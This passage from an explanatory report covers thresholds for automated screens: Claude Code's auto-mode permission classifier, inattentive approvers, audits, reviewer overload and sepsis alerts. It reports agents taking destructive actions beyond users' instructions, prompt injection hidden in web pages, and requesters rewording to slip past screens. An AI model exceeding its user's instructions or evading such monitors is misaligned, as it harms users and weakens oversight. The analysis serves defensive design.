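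The calculation assumes that losses add up. If a single deletion would ruin the company, its owner may want to limit the chance of any deletion during the task. A limit of 1% over 200 equally risky actions allows a probability of only about 0.005% for each, a twentieth of the original threshold. The actions also may not be independent, since an agent that has misunderstood the instruction may get dozens of them wrong at once. One question about the whole plan could then be worth far more than 200 questions about individual commands. A two-minute question that prevented half of the expected 90-minute loss would save a net 43 minutes.

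### Automatic permission in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode introduced in 2026 that replaces most of those requests with a classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually reverse. The classifier examines everything else in two stages, as the classifiers for harmful requests do.

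Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' ordinary work and misses on two sets of dangerous actions:

| Test | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

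The 17% is the most relevant miss rate because it comes from real behaviour, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee rejected an action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would be worth using unless a miss were more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. In 10,000 actions, it would prevent about 809 false alarms and let through about one more dangerous action. Most false alarms don't affect the user directly, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. In a session of 200 actions, the first stage alone would block about 17 harmless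 ones, compared with about one for both stages together.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Using more computation to assess how destructive a command is won't fix this kind of mistake, because the uncertainty is about what the user meant.

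BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from an independent test that focused on this uncertainty. The test's 128 scenarios varied how specific the instruction was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The counts imply that 51 of the misses never reached the classifier, presumably because the rules for safe actions let them through. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it examined. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and vague instructions were far more common than in ordinary work. The 81% is therefore no better than the 17% as an estimate of everyday performance, but it shows how much the miss rate depends on clear instructions.

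### Users who approve without reading

The case for automatic permission is largely that people do the same task badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

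The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%. The testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

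The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and it published no false-alarm rate for this experiment. Its data on real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

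The threshold for asking is higher when the user is inattentive. If the user catches only a share s of the mistakes, asking about the 500-minute deletion is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.001/s. The threshold is 0.7% if s is 13.6%, and 2% if s is 5%. Someone who clicks without reading spends less than half a minute on the question, which lowers these thresholds somewhat. Besides taking time, each extra question may make the user less attentive to the next one.

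Interruptions also limit what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. Many users had already found ways to avoid permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. For those users, even a classifier with a 17% miss rate is a large improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully.

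### Fixed rules or probability thresholds

A fixed rule requires approval for certain actions, such as deleting a database, however safe they appear. Its main advantage is that nobody has to estimate a tiny probability. A company would need about 3,000 similar deletions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is unwanted, and few companies delete that many databases.

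Fixed rules are also harder to manipulate. Text hidden in a web page can trick an agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the agent may then give a plausible reason for a dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, partly so that they can't persuade it, but it still has to interpret what the user meant. A rule that requires confirmation before every deletion doesn't depend on that interpretation.

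Fixed rules are weak because someone has to list the actions in advance. Anthropic writes of its own list of overly broad permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A rule that matches a particular delete command won't catch a short program that deletes the same files. The same command can also be harmless or disastrous depending on context. Sending code to a team's private storage is routine, while sending it to a public site could reveal a company's secrets. A rule broad enough to cover every dangerous case would trigger so many approval requests that users would stop reading them.

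A system that uses a probability threshold can take account of the destination, the instructions and whether a backup exists, so it can ask less often at the same level of risk, provided that its probabilities are good enough. Auto mode's classifier instead compares each action with written criteria and gives a yes-or-no decision, so its threshold is implicit in instructions such as "err on the side of blocking". A company that wanted to change the cost ratio would have to reword those instructions and measure the error rates again.

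Fixed rules are best for a short list of rare actions that nobody can undo. If two come up in a session of 200 actions, the rule takes one minute of the user's time. For the many routine commands, a classifier that considers context is better than a stream of requests that people approve by habit. Anthropic combines fixed rules with a classifier. Its auto mode is supposed never to approve "hard denies", a category that includes sending secrets outside the company. But the classifier still has to recognize the action, and it missed 5.7% of the artificial leaks. Withholding the password to a production database from the agent gives stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the action.

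Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This only helps if approval requests are rare enough for people to read them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to each of many small ones, although plans may simply be wrong more often.

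## Keeping a threshold valid after deployment

A threshold that is right when a company sets it can be wrong a few months later because the numbers used to set it have changed.

| What changes | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests become more or less common | The screen stops a different share of requests | Estimate the new prevalence and correct the probabilities |
| Harmful or harmless requests start to look different | Scores shift in a way that a change in prevalence can't explain | Label new requests, then recalibrate or retrain |
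| People learn what gets through | Requests bunch just below the threshold, and refused users try again | Test the screen against current ways of evading it |
| Reviewers get overloaded or copy the machine | Reviews get shorter, and reviewers miss planted test cases | Shorten the queue, add reviewers or hide the score |
| An error becomes more or less harmful | None in the scores | Recalculate the cost ratio with every new product or model |

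### Estimating prevalence without labels

A company always knows what share of requests its screen stops, even if nobody labels them. If the screen catches a share t of harmful requests and wrongly stops a share f of harmless ones, the share it stops is q = π × t + (1 − π) × f, where π is the prevalence. Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) introduced a version for any number of categories. The example screen catches 84% of harmful requests and stops 16% of harmless ones, so at a prevalence of 1% it stops 16.7% of all requests. If the share of all requests stopped rises to 22.8%, the estimated prevalence is (22.8% − 16%) / (84% − 16%), or 10%, and the company can apply the prevalence correction described earlier.

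*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) describes another method, which uses the probabilities themselves. The company averages them to estimate the prevalence, corrects them for that prevalence, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. This method requires a classifier that is well calibrated to begin with.

Both methods work poorly when harmful requests are rare. With 10,000 requests, chance alone moves the first estimate by about 1.1 percentage points either way, which is more than the 1% the company is trying to measure. A small error in f, the false-alarm rate, also distorts the estimate. If the true rate were 17% instead of 16%, the company would estimate a prevalence of 2.5% when the true prevalence was 1%. To measure a harm that occurs in 100 requests per million, the company would need to know its false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage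 point.

Like the prevalence correction, the estimate assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless requests has changed. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) states this condition formally. Suppose instead that the company gains many chemistry students as users, and harmless requests now score 0.23 higher on average. The screen again stops 22.8% of requests, and the formula again gives a prevalence of 10%, although the true prevalence is still 1%. The company would lower its score threshold from 0.995 to −0.20 and refuse two-thirds of its harmless requests. It should instead raise the threshold slightly, to 1.11.

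Checking a second cut-off would reveal the mistake. If prevalence had really risen to 10%, about 1.0% of requests would score above 3.30. With the chemistry students, only 0.2% do. When prevalence estimates from different cut-offs disagree by more than chance would explain, the cases themselves have probably changed.

### When the cases change

Recalibrating on old data doesn't help then, because those data don't reflect the new cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. The model was trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and used a threshold of 10%. When applied to patients from 2017 to 2019, it produced one more miss and seven more false alarms per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, than in the earlier period. Adding 1,500 unlabelled recent records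 to a model trained on data up to 2016 left the number of misses about the same.

Somebody therefore has to label new cases. A warning that cases look unfamiliar is useful but doesn't replace labeling. EcoTrust detected that ten new river stations were unfamiliar, but it couldn't identify which of its predictions were wrong. New equipment can also change the cases, as new satellite instruments did in the land-temperature records.

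Drift can be slow for years and then sudden. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift in a US Veterans Health Administration model between 2016 and 2019. A yearly check might have been enough then, but a pandemic or a product launch can change the cases within weeks.

### When people adapt

Suppose an insurer sends every claim above $1,000 for review. Dishonest claimants will soon learn the limit and file many claims for $950. The insurer's miss rate on last year's dishonest claims is a poor predictor of next year's, because last year's claimants didn't yet know the limit.

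The usual miss rate is also misleading when people keep trying. If a harmful request has a 16% chance of passing and each rewording has an independent chance, 58% of the people who try five times will get through. The company should therefore count how many people succeed as well as how many requests pass. The miss rate per request also rises once a successful wording spreads. If half of all harmful requests used a wording that the screen missed 90% of the time, and it still missed 16% of the rest, its overall miss rate would be 53%.

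A company can slow people's adaptation to the screen by hiding their scores and limiting repeated attempts. It also needs testers who regularly try to get past the current screen. Until it has their results, it should assume the true miss rate is higher than the last one it measured. Lowering the threshold may help only until people adapt again.

### Cases that nobody checks

When a bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its formal treatment in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to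 Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of selective labels from hiring, policing, lending and content moderation.

The example company has this problem with both refused and passed requests. It can't tell from a refusal alone whether refusing was right, and a harmful request that passes goes unnoticed unless it causes visible harm or somebody reads it. Suppose the company confirms the 84 harmful requests it stopped and learns from complaints about two of the 16 it missed. It would calculate a miss rate of 2/86, or 2.3%, when the true rate is 16%. If it then labelled every other passed request as harmless and trained a new classifier on those labels, it would teach the classifier to pass the 14 harmful requests it hadn't found.

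A screen can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses this problem in medicine. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors prevent 30 of those 50 cases. The records will show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones. Raising the threshold because of those records would take treatment away from patients who were benefiting from it.

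### What an audit can and cannot find

The remedy for selective labels is to have people read a random sample of all cases, regardless of the screen's decision. Even a small sample of refused requests is informative because false alarms are so common among them.

Passed requests are much harder to audit because misses are rare. Suppose the company reads 1,000 of them and finds no miss. If 0.3% of passed requests were harmful, it would still find none 5% of the time (0.997^1000). So at 95% confidence, the audit can only rule out a rate above 0.3%, or 3,000 misses per million passed requests. In the example, a rate of 0.3% would mean 25 misses in 8,333 passed requests, a miss rate of about 23%. To rule out more than ten misses per million, the company would have to read about 300,000 passed requests and find no miss. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours.

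Auditors' mistakes weaken the result further. If they overlook one harmful request in five, an audit of 1,000 requests that finds none harmful is still consistent with a contamination rate of up to 0.375%. Auditors should not know whether the screen passed a request, because knowing could influence their judgement.

Sampling more heavily near the threshold finds more misses for the same work. In the example, the requests that score between 0.5 and the threshold of 0.995 make up 18% of those passed but contain 57% of the misses. The danger is a new kind of harmful request that the screen confidently scores as safe. The table shows how many misses 1,000 audits would find on average if 50 such requests, all scoring below 0.5, joined the usual 10,000:

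| How the company chooses 1,000 passed requests | Usual misses found | New misses found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 800 near the threshold, 200 from the rest | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| All near the threshold | 6.1 | 0 |

The mixed audit is a reasonable compromise, although it would find none of the new misses about 23% of the time. To estimate the total number of misses, the company must weight each one it finds by the inverse of its chance of selection. A miss near the threshold counts as about 1.9 misses and one from the remaining cases as about 35, so finding a single miss far below the threshold can change the estimate greatly.

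*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting to adjust a threshold continuously. The system sends every low-confidence decision to a reviewer and spot-checks the others at random. Suppose the spot-check rate is 5% and at most 10% of errors should escape review. An error found by a spot check moves the threshold 17 steps towards more review, and an error found in a routine review moves it a tenth of a step back. The two movements balance when 10% of errors escape.

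The guarantee holds even if people adapt to past decisions, which few other methods allow, but it is weak when errors are rare. With a step size of 0.05, the expected share of errors that escape could differ from the target by up to 40 divided by the expected number of errors, which is one percentage point for 4,000 errors and 40 points for 100. Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of language model responses, in which 30% and 21% of the responses were unsafe. They assume that the reviewer is always right.

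### Reviewers under pressure

Reviewers do worse work when they have too much to do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on their workload as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of cases times the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. It cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

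Suppose the example company's reviewers have 5,000 minutes for each 10,000 requests. At the current threshold they get 1,667 cases and can spend three minutes on each. If the company lowers the threshold so that the screen misses only 5% of harmful requests, they get about 3,670 cases and have 1.4 minutes for each. If reviewers miss 5% of the harmful requests they see when they have three minutes and 20% when they have 1.4, the company would catch 76 harmful requests after the change instead of 80. Lowering the threshold again in response would leave even less time for each case, and reviewers would miss a larger share.

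The average workload can hide this problem. In one dataset in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), an average of 46% of cases went to review, but the share exceeded 50% in 41% of the periods tested. A team that could handle 50% would have had enough capacity on average but too little in those periods. How reviewers respond to a long queue matters as much as the delay. A model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that they will check fewer AI outputs, so more will pass without any review.

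Alarm fatigue adds to the problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. Analysts in another study felt that their decisions got worse under constant false alarms, but that evidence comes from interviews, not measured accuracy.

Reviewers may also defer to the AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so these figures can't predict error rates in a clinic.

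The size of the effect varies between settings. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice. Asking reviewers whether they trust the system is therefore a poor test of how much they rely on it. A better test is to have them record a judgement before they see the score, and to plant cases with known answers in their queue.

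### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarizes an independent test that Wong, Singh and colleagues at the university published in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

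Moving the threshold could not have fixed this, because the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. It raised alerts for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, and its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Singh attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which used billing records and dated the onset from when a doctor intervened. This was a selective-labels problem, because the model had learned to recognize sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

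The number of sepsis alerts changed quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how much of the rise came from sicker patients and how much from COVID-19 cases that only resembled sepsis.

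Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. They compared the systems at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Score threshold | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
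|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and at every site it outperformed the old version, which ran silently alongside it. At Michigan it caught 60% of cases, while the old version caught 33% in the 2021 study at about the same false-alarm rate. The two studies define sepsis differently, so that comparison is rough. But the share of correct alerts at Michigan rose only from 12% to 13%, partly because a smaller share of the patients in the new study had sepsis. The thresholds also varied from 14 to 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another's.

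The 60% may be too high. The study counts sepsis only when doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so patients with unrecognized sepsis count as not having it. An alert could also prompt those orders and so be counted as correct. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't change after the new version was introduced, which suggests this effect was small.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained model silently in nine hospitals to avoid influencing doctors. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They found no drift over about six months. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% depending on the definition, so changing the definition could require a new threshold even if the patients stayed the same.

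Counting patients also understates the work, because one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports six false alerts for each true one when each hospital stay was counted once, but 24 when predictions were assessed hour by hour. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. The test may be too harsh, because it counted an alert nine hours before sepsis as false even if a doctor could have used it. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts to protect its staff should check which true alerts it loses.

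Epic told Vaidya, a healthcare reporter, that studies critical of its models had largely tested the first generation. This is fair to the current product, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. Their study did not test whether the new alerts reduce deaths.

### A review routine

Regulators encourage hospitals to monitor their models but don't specify how, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. An organization therefore has to write its own monitoring routine, and a short one is enough to start with.

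For every case, including those that pass, the system should log:

- the score, the threshold and the version of the classifier;
- what the system did, and whether the person tried again;
- the reviewer's decision and the time it took;
- for audited cases, the chance that the audit would select them.

The organization should recompute the threshold on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, and whenever it changes the classifier, gains a new group of users or revises its estimate of the harm from an error. It should also investigate unusual changes in the share of cases stopped. At 10,000 requests a day, the share stopped by the example screen should fall outside 15.6% to 17.8% by chance only about once a year. After such a change, the organization should first label a sample of recent cases, because the right response depends on whether the prevalence or the cases themselves have changed.

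Automatic fallbacks need testing too. In one stress test from *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, a system that should have sent every case to review after severe drift still handled 99% of them automatically.

One named person should be responsible for the threshold and for both the misses and the false alarms it produces. Data scientists can update the probabilities, but whoever is accountable for the harm must approve any change to the cost ratio. Review staff shouldn't be able to raise the threshold just to shorten their queue. They do need a way to pause a failing system quickly, as Michigan did, with a deadline for deciding what replaces it. Before any planned change takes effect, the new threshold should run alongside the old one without affecting decisions, and people should read a sample of the cases that the two would handle differently.
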